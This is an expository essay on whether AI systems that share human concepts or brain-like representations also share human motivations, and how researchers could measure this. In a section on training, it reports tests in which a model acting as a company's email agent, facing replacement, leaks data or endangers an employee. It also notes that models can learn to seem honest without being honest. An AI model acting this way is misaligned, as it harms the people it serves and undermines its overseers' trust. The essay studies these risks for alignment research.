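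No later study appears to have trained a language model on brain recordings of moral judgement, but more recent papers have examined how models represent moral concepts. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models learn from pretraining alone to separate these concepts much as human labels do. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained classifiers to detect six kinds of moral concern, including harm, cheating and betrayal. The directions the classifiers found in the models' activity overlapped but did not merge into a single direction for morality.

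The same paper examines dilemmas in which two kinds of concern conflict, as when telling the truth would betray a friend. It concludes that the model represents the tension between them rather than a verdict it has already reached. A model that represents both concerns might still tell the truth, protect the friend or do whatever the user asks.

### Same video, different stakes

Researchers could separate motivation from content and from general appraisals by keeping a video the same and changing which outcome benefits the viewer. Suppose they show people videos of dog races and, before each race, give half the viewers a €20 bet on the dog in red and the other half a €20 bet on the dog in blue. Everyone then sees the same race with the same amount of money at stake, so both groups should watch about equally closely. But if the dog in red wins, only the viewers with a bet on it are pleased.

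A simple model of one voxel's response is

response = c + s × b

where c is the part that depends on the video, s is +1 if the viewer's dog wins and −1 if it loses, and b is how strongly the voxel responds to the viewer's own result. If the average response is 7 in viewers who bet on red and 3 in those who bet on blue, c is 5 and b is 2.

A network that receives only the video has the same activity whichever dog a viewer has bet on, so an encoding model based on that activity must make the same prediction for everyone. The model could predict c perfectly for thousands of races and still provide no information about b. The emotion studies have this limitation because they gave every viewer's encoding model the same features for a given video, whatever the video meant to that viewer.

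The researchers could then tell the network which dog each viewer had bet on. If its activity now predicted the difference between the viewers, it would represent what was good for each of them. The match would be impressive, but the network would still be appraising the outcome for the viewers rather than for itself.

To separate content from appraisal, researchers need people who judge the same video differently. They could show a race to someone who loves the sport and someone who thinks it is cruel, and ask each to rate it. If a region's activity followed each viewer's own ratings, the content of the video could not explain the difference between the viewers. Using viewers' own ratings would also address Horikawa and colleagues' concern that the ratings in their study came from people other than those scanned.

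Even a viewer who hopes that red will win can only watch. To measure motivation, researchers would have to let viewers affect the result, perhaps by squeezing a handle to improve their dog's chances. They could then look for brain activity that predicted how hard each viewer squeezed, and compare it with activity during races in which squeezing made no difference. Horikawa and colleagues similarly suggest using games, social interaction and pictures of loved ones in future studies. The same test would be harder to set up for a language model, because researchers can't assume that it would want €20.

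## Whether shared concepts make shared goals easier to reach

A network that represents honesty much as people do may not be motivated to be honest, but it might still be easier to make honest than a network that has no such concept. This is a more modest claim than that similar representations show similar motivation, and there is better evidence for it. The argument has four steps:

1. To care about honesty or suffering, a system needs a concept of it that is close to ours.
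2. A system that represents the world much as people do probably has that concept.
3. Training then only has to connect the concept to the system's choices, which takes fewer examples than building the concept as well.
4. The system will apply what it learned to new cases as people intended, because it groups cases as people do.

In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that people and machines need to share the concepts they use to understand the world before anyone can try to align their values.

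### Finding human concepts in a machine

Suppose a woman wants a robot to keep her dog happy. If the robot predicts events by tracking the positions of atoms, its model of the world may have no part that corresponds to the dog, let alone to the dog's happiness. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, called this problem ontology identification. A system's ontology is the set of things its model of the world contains, and the problem is to find the parts that correspond to what people care about.

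The problem would be easier if the natural abstraction hypothesis were true. Its best-known advocate is John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. The hypothesis is that for most physical systems, a short summary is enough to predict the system's effects at a distance, that people's everyday concepts are such summaries, and that most other intelligent systems will learn the same ones. For example, to predict whether a dog will reach an open biscuit tin, it helps to know where the dog is and whether it is hungry, but not where each of its hairs is.

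Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, formalize part of this idea. They prove when two agents that make the same predictions, but explain what they observe with different hidden variables, must have one agent's variable be a function of the other's. Roughly, the first agent's variable has to account for everything that separate parts of the data have in common, and each part has to be enough to infer it. The bias of a coin comes close to meeting both conditions. Someone who knows the bias learns nothing more about the next thousand flips from the last thousand, and either thousand is enough to estimate the bias. It is unclear whether a concept like kindness comes close to meeting them.

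Wentworth is more confident that AI systems will share our concepts of the things we care about than that they will have a simple concept of human values. In *Alignment By Default*, he estimated about a 10% chance that AI would be aligned if developers carried on as they were.

### Alice and the bakery

A machine with the wrong concepts can misread what people want. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. She can reach the bakery only by cutting through an unlocked building, but she thinks the building is locked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

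Suppose the observer begins with even odds on the two preferences and assumes that Alice goes to the place she prefers 90% of the time if she can. After seeing her enter the restaurant, the observer gives only a 10% chance that she prefers the bakery. Now suppose the observer allows an 80% chance that she doesn't know about the shortcut, in which case she would go to the restaurant whatever she preferred. The chance that she prefers the bakery is then

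0.82 / (0.82 + 0.98) ≈ 0.46

because a bakery lover would enter the restaurant with probability 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8, or 0.82, and a fast food lover with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8, or 0.98.

Rane and colleagues tested two programs that inferred a simulated walker's preferences from its routes through mazes. One program assumed that the walker understood the shortcuts, and when the walker didn't, it confidently inferred the wrong preference. The other estimated the walker's concepts and preferences together and inferred the right one. The judgements of 100 people who watched the same routes were much closer to the second program's. This supports the first step of the argument, though it also shows that a machine doesn't have to share someone's concepts if it can work out what they are.

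### Learning from a few examples

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, tested whether human-like representations help a network learn from few examples. They imagine a teacher who describes a new object by answering questions such as "Is it more like a dog or a cat?" If the student's representation disagrees with the teacher's on a share ε of these questions, each answer carries

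C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information. With no disagreement, C is 1. With 10% disagreement it is 0.53, so the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers, and with 25% disagreement the student needs about 5.3 times as many. At 50% the answers are useless. Beyond that they become useful again, because a student who knows that most answers are wrong for them can reverse them.

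The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relationship, with the worst learning at medium similarity. Sucholutsky and Griffiths found this pattern when they compared 491 vision networks with more than 425,000 human judgements of how alike pictures were. Similarity predicted about 20% of the variation in how well the networks learned new categories from a single example each. It was also associated with better performance on photographs that most networks misclassify. The five most human-like networks got 60% of these right, compared with 10% for five average ones and 31% for the five least human-like. Some of this gap reflects general ability, since the correlations were at most about 0.24 once the researchers allowed for accuracy on ordinary photographs.

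Similarity to people therefore helped but was not necessary. However, these networks were learning to name things, which is very different from learning what to value.

### Learning which actions people approve of

For *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023), Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as refusing to pay a taxi driver after a ride, and asked people to rate each one from 0 to 100 for morality and nine other qualities. Other people judged how similar the actions were. The researchers then took similarity scores for the same actions from 20 language models and gave each set to a simple learning agent as its fixed representation of the actions.

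On each turn, the agent chose from ten actions and received a reward close to the human rating. It learned from 25 of the actions, and the researchers then tested its choices among the other 25. Agents with more human-like representations generally chose better. The correlation between similarity and average reward on the new actions was 0.63 for morality, 0.41 for honesty and 0.23 for enjoyability. Similarity brought no significant benefit when the agents had to pick difficult actions.

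As a control, Wynn and colleagues rewarded some agents for choosing actions with long descriptions. They also gave some agents a representation based only on length. These are the average rewards during learning:

| Agent's representation | Rewarded for moral actions | Rewarded for long descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Human similarity judgements | 80 | 70 |
| Similarity in length | 44 | 80 |

Human-like representations are therefore particularly useful for learning human values, not just for learning in general. But the agent with human similarity judgements also did quite well at choosing long descriptions when it was rewarded for doing so. Wynn and colleagues call representational similarity "helpful (although not sufficient)".

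The benefit nearly disappeared when nine large language models played the game themselves, with a correlation of only 0.1 between similarity and reward. Most of the models averaged fewer than one immoral choice during learning, so they had little room to improve.

### Larger models

Recent experiments on larger models show how much a model's existing concepts can affect what it learns from examples, though they did not vary how human-like the models' representations were. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a Llama model on documents that explained a taste in cheese. The first copy's documents attributed the taste to a belief in affordable goods, and the second's to a fondness for America. Both copies then learned from the same examples, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first preferred cheaper art and transport, while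 the second expressed more pro-American political opinions.

The researchers also trained models on documents about a set of ethical principles before a harder test, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and has a chance to leak data or endanger an employee. Training on the documents and then on ordinary conversations reduced harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Models that had read the documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer example conversations to reach a given level of safety. This advantage shrank when there were many examples that included reasoning.

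Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report a similar benefit from including reasons in training. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI resisting temptation reduced misbehaviour on similar tests from 22% to only 15%. When the examples also discussed the ethics of the choice, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. A small set of conversations in which Claude advised people on their own dilemmas worked as well as a set 28 times larger that closely resembled the tests, and it improved behaviour more widely.

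The Llama models presumably had a concept of "affordable" before they were trained on any text about cheese. Training on the documents seems to have connected that concept to the examples, as the third step of the argument requires.

Other researchers have directly trained networks to be more brain-like. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) describes speech models trained to predict the brain activity of several people at once. Their match with brain activity improved by up to 50%, and it also improved for new people and new recordings. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* mentions a proposal that brain-aligned models may be safer, but it tests only their language skills. Karpov and colleagues tried to improve models' moral judgement with brain recordings but did not succeed. No published study appears to have tested whether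 a brain-tuned model learns a human value from fewer examples than an ordinary one.

### The same concept, the opposite goal

A con artist needs an accurate idea of trust, and a machine could use its concepts in the same way. The learning rule that Wynn and colleagues analyse shows how little protection a shared representation gives. The agent predicts people's ratings of new actions as

ŷ = K*ᵀK⁻¹y

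where y is the ratings it has seen, K describes how similar the rated actions are to one another, and K* how similar they are to the new ones. If the ratings run from −50 to 50 and someone reverses their signs, every prediction also changes sign. The agent would learn to prefer cruelty from exactly as many examples as it needed to learn to prefer kindness.

Defenders of the argument can reply that developers choose the examples, and few of them want a cruel machine. That answers the objection about deliberate reversal, but developers could also choose examples that fit more than one goal. If they reward only answers that they can check, a model that tries to be honest and one that tries to seem honest will earn the same rewards. A model with human-like concepts can represent both aims, just as the cheese examples fitted both affordability and patriotism. Developers would need examples in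 which being honest and seeming honest lead to different answers, and they would have to recognise those cases themselves.

Existing representations can also help bad behaviour spread. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's activity before harmful fine-tuning could predict how well or badly it would behave on particular questions after the fine-tuning. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) suggests that when a task is hard to learn, earlier exposure to the bad version builds representations that let bad behaviour from narrow training spread to other subjects.

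### The few concepts that matter

A high average similarity can hide a serious difference. Wynn and colleagues used 50 actions, which make 1,225 pairs, and each action appears in only 49 of them, or 4%. A model could represent one action in a completely inhuman way and still score high overall, even if that action would do the most harm.

Researchers can reduce this risk by measuring only the similarities that matter for a particular lesson. When Wynn and colleagues compared only the similarities between actions the agent had learned about and new ones, the correlation with reward for morality rose from 0.63 to 0.77. But researchers have to know which comparisons matter.

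Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, show that people's intuitions may be a poor guide to how training a model on one value affects others. They trained four models on 49 values separately, then measured how each value's training changed the models' behaviour on 66 values. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values hardly predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the models' internal activity when they applied the values was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45. The paper also cites work in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. The models organised the values in similar ways, with an average correlation of 0.84, but Liu and colleagues did not compare them with people.

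### Unusual cases

Most similarity scores come from everyday pictures and sentences, but a powerful AI might have to make decisions in situations nobody has faced before. Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured similarity on ordinary photographs and found that it predicted learning less well for small greyscale pictures of clothes, and even less well for handwritten digits.

The more human-like networks performed better on paintings, sketches and misleading photographs, so the advantage can extend somewhat beyond familiar cases. But people agree on what a sketch of a dog shows, while they may not agree on whether deleting one of two identical copies of a conscious program would be killing. A machine that shared their concepts perfectly would have the same uncertainty.

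### Examples that point the other way

A little contrary training can change how a model acts, even when it has the right concept. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, had models choose crews for trading ships. They trained one model on documents about a charter of fair rules, then on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable. When the two choices differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter, that share fell to 13%, although the model retained its knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often in conversation.

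Models also did not reliably follow the rules that the examples left out, even when they knew them. Learning about the charter raised compliance with these rules from 19% to 53% in one model, but only from 26% to 37% in another. After reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning but then chose the more profitable crew.

These results limit the fourth step of the argument more than the third. Shared concepts can make a goal much easier to teach when the examples consistently favour it, but they do not preserve that goal when other examples favour something else. Having a close enough concept makes a shared goal possible, much as knowing the way to the kitchen makes it possible for a dog to deliver a newspaper there. Today's language models probably have close enough versions of most everyday moral concepts, so making their representations even more human-like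 may help less than choosing better examples.

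## How motivational convergence could be measured

To find out whether a person and an AI system want the same things, researchers would have to measure which outcomes each pursues, what each gives up for them, and how those outcomes and sacrifices change with circumstances. Similarity scores comparing brain activity with neural-network representations don't measure any of this. No published study appears to have made the whole comparison. Methods exist for most of its parts, but each can give misleading results.

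### Choices

The simplest method is to offer a choice. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they would prefer. The outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike. The models had to answer "A" or "B".

The researchers then calculated a utility for each outcome, a number that shows how strongly a model prefers it to the others. In their formula, the probability that a model chooses x over y is

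P = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies from one occasion to the next, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal curve. If x has a utility of 3, y has a utility of 2 and both have a σ of 1, the model will choose x 76% of the time. If y's utility is only 1, the figure rises to 92%.

This formula fitted the choices of larger models better. The largest models had cyclic preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x) in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three. Mazeika and colleagues also used the utilities to calculate exchange rates. For example, GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States.

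Researchers could give people the same pairs and correlate their utilities with the models'. Mazeika and colleagues compared the models' views on American policies with those of politicians, but they used a language model to simulate the politicians. The simulated Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 with the simulated Donald Trump. If real people differ nearly as much, a model's agreement with people will be hard to interpret until researchers also know how well people agree with one another.

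Critics object that a model's answers depend on how researchers ask. For example, when offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o picked whichever was option A. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference between the two, because GPT-4o consistently chose the money when they raised the amount to $10,000 and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They therefore ask every question in both orders and average the answers.

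A forced choice can make a slight leaning look like a firm preference. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated an earlier comparison of lives in different countries but let GPT-4o answer "no preference", which it did for every pair of countries. When they removed that option, it again valued lives unequally. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models gave neutral answers to between 48.2% and 100% of direct questions about their preferences when such answers were available. But a neutral answer isn't necessarily more accurate, because a model may have learned in training to say that all lives are equal even if it would favor some when allocating an ambulance.

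The surrounding task also affects the results. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's rankings hardly changed when they translated the questions, added typing errors or put the questions after pages of computer code. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026, *LLMs Contain Multitudes*) instead had five models make their choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The outcomes stayed in broadly the same order, but the median shift in exchange rates was a factor of 2.47, enough to turn a rate of ten lives to one into about four to one, or 25 to one.

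*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports a test of 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term options. Some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points between framings, while others barely changed. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes choosing coherently from ignoring irrelevant features, since a model can rank risky options sensibly, with few preference cycles, and still be swayed by such features.

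People's choices, like models', change with wording and setting, so instability alone doesn't show that a model has no preferences. Researchers could vary the wording and setting in the same ways for people and models and see whether their choices shift in the same direction.

### Costs

Preferring one sentence to another requires no sacrifice. Researchers who study animals often measure what an animal will put up with, such as how much cold it will bear to reach better food. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, adapted this idea for nine language models. They asked each model to pick 1, 2 or 3, told it to win as many points as possible, and warned that picking 3 would bring a momentary feeling of pain. Without the warning, every model picked 3 in all 50 runs.

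The researchers then raised the stated pain from 1 to 10. Each step cut GPT-4o's odds of picking 3 by about 80%. GPT-4o and two other models mostly took the points when the pain was mild and mostly gave them up once it passed a certain level. Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided even the mildest pain.

The result shows how the models traded points against pain, but no one could verify that they felt any pain, and they had no use for the points. Their training text also included many descriptions of what people will do to avoid pain. Keeling and colleagues conclude that some models may represent in detail how strongly such feelings motivate behavior, which is different from being motivated by them.

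Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, let three Claude models explore four virtual rooms full of letters. One room had letters on topics that matched the model's stated preferences, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks and insults. In some sessions, the model had 200 coins, and entering the favourite room cost 20 while entering the insulting one cost 2. In others, the model earned coins for entering any room, and earned the most for the insulting one. The models' behaviour matched their stated preferences fairly well, though the match varied by model and condition. However, the price was low, since a model that paid 20 coins once could stay and read all 20 letters, and it is hard to say what a coin is worth to Claude.

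Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work for what they said they preferred. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of further choices correctly. They then asked each model to write essays, translations, grant summaries and reports on technical failures for a competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

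| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Told to make a strong effort or not | 76.8% |
| Told it was "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could therefore write better when told to, but the prospect of a preferred outcome made no detectable difference. This is good evidence that fitted utilities can fail to motivate. Some of the outcomes the models ranked might still motivate them, because they may not have believed in the sponsor. Developers also train models to do good work for everyone, so their preferences may not affect their effort, just as a conscientious nurse treats patients she dislikes as carefully as her favourites. Zhou and Ackerman did not test people on the same tasks.

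Motivation can also be measured by the better opportunities someone passes up to pursue a goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compares how strongly people and models stick to a goal when better ones are available. The average persistence score was 3.17 for people, 2.49 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.55 for GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched goals in only 10 of 40 runs, too few for the researchers to calculate a score. Gemini and the people each completed about 39 goals on average, so people and models can achieve similar results while making different trade-offs. People also varied about three times as much as repeated runs of Gemini did.

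### Devaluation

An agent that acts to get an outcome should stop when the outcome loses its value. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes the standard test. A rat learns an action that earns food and then eats until it is full. Researchers let it perform the action again but give it no food, so that it can't learn anything new about the consequences. If the rat carries on anyway, it was acting out of habit rather than for the food.

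A dog that still fetches the newspaper after filling up on biscuits may be acting out of habit, or it may want something else, such as praise. If the dog stops fetching, that doesn't show how it worked out what to do. It might have planned each step, or it might have combined the food's new value with stored predictions, as an agent with successor features does.

An animal can also fail the test for reasons other than habit. Rats that had learned to earn salt did not repeat the action when they suddenly needed salt, until they had tasted it in that state. A language model might keep acting as before because it hasn't understood that anything has changed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly warns that an agent's consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than a lack of goal-directed behaviour.

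With language models, the greater danger is that they pass the test without having the motivation it is meant to detect. If researchers write that the points no longer count, the model can stop collecting them only because such stories usually continue that way. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, call this extrapolation from training text. They examined 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or induced comparable states in them, and found that none had ruled it out.

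Schulz and Scheuber distinguish changes that researchers describe to a model from changes it learns about through the consequences of its own actions. Consequences are better for a devaluation test because the text doesn't state what should happen next. They also propose having other models predict the result. If those models correctly predict how a person who had read the same text would respond, the result could reflect either a changed motive or a continuation of the story.

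### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a record of behaviour and works out a reward function that would explain it. Researchers have to assume something about how the agent chooses, and a common assumption is that

P(a) = exp(βr(a)) / Σ exp(βr)

P(a) is the probability of action a, r(a) is its reward, and the sum covers all available actions. β controls how reliably the agent picks the action with the highest reward. For example, if fetching the newspaper is worth 1 to a dog, staying in its basket is worth 0, and β is 2, the dog will fetch the newspaper 88% of the time.

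But if fetching is worth −1 and β is −2, the two minus signs cancel and the formula gives 88% again. The same behaviour could therefore come from a dog that likes fetching newspapers and tends to do what it likes, or from one that dislikes fetching them and tends to do what it likes least.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of this in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, so researchers couldn't identify an agent's reward function even if they knew what it would do in every possible situation. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because the perverse explanation can be almost as simple as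 the sensible one. An explanation in which the agent wants nothing and just behaves that way can be simpler than either.

People rarely have this trouble with one another, because they assume that other people choose roughly as they do. If a neighbour keeps going to concerts, they infer that he likes music, not that he hates it and keeps failing to avoid it. It is less clear which assumptions are safe for a language model. Researchers could start with the fairly weak assumption that the model usually takes actions it expects to lead to what it wants, and report how much their conclusions change when they relax it.

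### The distance between two rewards

If researchers have a reward function for each system, they can measure how far apart the two are. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced a measure called EPIC for this in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). Two reward functions can look different and still favour the same behaviour. For example, a concert hall could give visitors a bonus at the door and take it back as they leave. EPIC first removes differences of this kind, then correlates the two rewards across a chosen range of situations. The distance is

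D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

where ρ is the correlation. It runs from 0 to 1.

Vera's scores for the three evenings were 2, 1 and 3, and Otto's were −2, −1 and −3. Standard similarity scores could not tell the two neighbours apart, but their rewards have a correlation of −1, which gives the maximum distance:

| Compared with Vera's 2, 1, 3 | Correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The same scores doubled: 4, 2, 6 | 1 | 0 |
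| Ida: 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Otto: −2, −1, −3 | −1 | 1 |

The distance between two reward functions is only as accurate as the reward functions being compared. Researchers can look up the reward function of an agent they trained, but they have to infer a person's through inverse reinforcement learning, which is uncertain. They also have to describe outcomes in terms that apply to both the agent and the person.

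EPIC can also hide a rare but serious disagreement. Suppose two agents score 100 outcomes as 1 or −1, and the first agent gives each score to 50 outcomes. They agree on 99 outcomes, but the first scores a building burning down as −1 and the second scores it as 1. The correlation between their scores is 0.98, and the EPIC distance is only 0.10. Researchers can reduce this risk by giving more weight to the outcomes that matter most, but they must decide in advance which those are.

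### Looking inside at the moment of choice

Brain recordings could be more useful if researchers compared only the activity that bears on a decision. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) shows how to do this for object recognition. Suppose the task is to tell cats from dogs. For each brain or network, the researchers find the direction in its activity that best separates cat pictures from dog pictures. A picture's position along that direction is its decision variable, which shows how strongly the activity favours one answer. They then correlate the decision variables of two systems, picture by picture.

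To correct for noise, researchers split each system's neurons or units into two halves and divide the correlation between systems by the correlation between halves of the same system. If those correlations were 0.2 and 0.5, the corrected correlation would be 0.4.

Two monkeys correlated with each other at about 0.57, while the 43 vision networks tested averaged only 0.29 with the monkeys. Networks that were better at recognising objects tended to match the monkeys less well (r = −0.70). Results from encoding models have often suggested the opposite trend, so focusing on the decision can change the result considerably.

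Nobody appears to have used this method to compare what people and language models value. Researchers could look for the direction that separates options a system accepts from those it rejects, but they would have to sort the options by each system's own choices. If they sorted evenings into musical and quiet ones instead, Vera and Otto would seem to agree. The direction that best separates the options may also not be the one the system uses to decide. It might reflect attention, for example, since people often look longer at what they are about to choose.

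Copying activity from one system into another tests whether that activity affects behaviour. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, trained networks to respond once for each symbol they were shown, after the whole series had ended. The method finds the part of each network's activity that encodes the number and copies it from one network into the other. If the first network has been shown five symbols and the second two, the second should respond five times after the copy. Grant also used the method to find differences between language models fine-tuned to be toxic or non-toxic.

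A successful swap could be misleading in a study of motivation. Suppose researchers copied the value signal from an agent considering its favourite concert into an agent considering a dull lecture, and the second agent bought a ticket to the lecture. The two agents would have the same internal code for "worth having", but they might use it for entirely different things. Researchers also can't copy activity into a person's brain nearly this precisely. Grant offers a version of the method for cases where researchers can intervene in only one of the two systems, but its evidence is less direct.

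### Why data are scarce

The large collections of brain recordings mostly come from people who were reading, listening or looking at pictures. Valuation is harder to record, partly because it involves the striatum, which is deep in the brain. EEG is cheap but mainly picks up activity near the surface. fMRI reaches the striatum, but the person has to lie still in a scanner. Implanted electrodes record only a few cells.

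The choices that reveal most about what someone wants are also among the hardest to record. Researchers average many repetitions to reduce noise. This works for a monkey choosing between two juices, which it can do hundreds of times, but not for a person deciding whether to leave a job or forgive a brother.

Researchers must also decide what to offer a language model, which has no use for physical rewards such as juice or a kayak. Keeling and colleagues note that language models have no bodies or physiological needs, so they had to tell the models about pain instead of causing it. A researcher can make a rat hungry by withholding food, but telling a model that it is hungry only gives it a role to play. Effort has no agreed counterpart in language models either. A longer answer uses more computing power, but nobody has shown that a model treats this as something to avoid, as a tired person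 treats another flight of stairs.

### Training on valuation signals

Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using recordings from valuation regions to train AI models. Developers already use people's ratings of answers to train models. Donoso suggests recording the raters' brain activity too, and calls this reinforcement learning from human brain. The training would aim to increase the average of

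r(x, y) + αB(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

r is the predicted rating of answer y to question x, and B is a number taken from brain activity in regions such as the striatum or ventromedial prefrontal cortex. π is the probability that the model gives this answer, and π₀ is the probability under an earlier version of the model. The last term discourages the model from changing too much, while α and β set the weight of each part. Most answers would never have a human reader, so another model could learn to predict B from the available recordings.

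Donoso argues that ratings leave out much of what happens when people judge something, such as how confident they are or how hard they find the decision. The paper is theoretical and tests none of this, though it cites a 2026 study by Zhang and others that used EEG to help match generated images to people's preferences. Its survey of the field rates the available research on using valuation signals as low.

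The proposal might improve a model's grasp of what people value, but the signal could also reward the wrong thing. Suppose an honest answer has a rating of 0.7 and a brain signal of 0.2, while a flattering one has 0.6 and 0.8. If α is 0.5 and the last term is the same for both, the totals are 0.8 and 1.0, so training would favour the flattering answer even though the rater preferred the honest one. The model would also learn to produce answers that people find rewarding, which it could do without finding them rewarding itself. Once developers had trained a model on valuation signals, a close match to those signals would be poor evidence of anything other than that training.

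### A study that combines the measures

Suppose researchers recruit 60 people and a language model that can act as an agent. They choose 20 good causes, such as treatment for injured dogs, smoke alarms for old houses and music lessons for children, and put real money into a fund for each. A donation can matter to a participant who gets nothing from it, so the researchers don't need a reward that both people and a model could consume.

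They also train two copies of the model, one to support the causes that people in an earlier survey liked best and the other to avoid them. If the tests can't distinguish between these copies, they can't reveal anything about the original.

Each participant first chooses between pairs of causes, with "no preference" as an option. The researchers present each pair in both orders and in three settings: as a plain question, during office work and while writing a story. They then fit utilities to each participant's choices in each setting.

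Next, every participant gets a puzzle to solve in 100 steps and may give up some of the steps to trigger donations to different causes, which lowers their puzzle score. The researchers tell everyone they may use the steps as they like, so that a model doesn't ignore the causes merely because it treats finishing the puzzle as required. Giving up a step may not matter equally to a person and a model, so the researchers compare how participants divide the steps they give up among the causes, not how many they give up in total.

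Halfway through, the dogs' fund stops working. Participants see in the accounts that its latest donations have come back unspent, but nobody tells them what to conclude. The researchers then offer the same choices without showing any more accounts. Later, the accounts show that the fund is working again. Other language models read the instructions and predict what a person would do at each stage, and the researchers give less weight to any result those models predict correctly.

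The people make some of their choices in an fMRI scanner, and the researchers record the model's activity just before it makes the same choices. They use half of the choices to find the direction in each participant's activity that separates accepted offers from rejected ones, then compare decision variables on the other half. Finally, they infer a reward function for each participant, assuming that participants usually choose the option they expect to lead to the outcomes they want, and calculate the EPIC distances.

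| Measure | Counts for convergence | Counts against convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | The model agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another, in all three settings | The model's favourite causes depend mainly on the setting |
| Costs | It gives up most steps for the causes that people give up most for | It gives up none, or divides them without regard to the cause |
| Devaluation | It stops paying into the dogs' fund, keeps paying into the others, and starts again when the fund works | It keeps paying into the broken fund, or stops paying into all of them |
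| Reward distance | It is about as close to people as they are to one another | It is as far from people as the copy trained to avoid their favourite causes |
| Decision variables | They correlate with people's about as well as people's do with one another | They have no correlation with people's, or a negative one |

The costs and devaluation tests should count the most, because a model could pass the choice test just by knowing what people like. The brain comparison should count the least, because a model might care about injured dogs through a process very unlike activity in the human prefrontal cortex. A poor match with the brain would therefore not outweigh good results on the other tests.

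The best evidence for convergence would be a model that passed the three behavioural tests in ways the forecasts had not predicted, while the copy trained to avoid people's favourite causes failed those tests. Even this result would apply only to charitable giving under these conditions. The clearest evidence against convergence would be a model that ranked the causes just as people did but would not give up a single step for any of them, although the copy trained to support those causes gave up steps readily.
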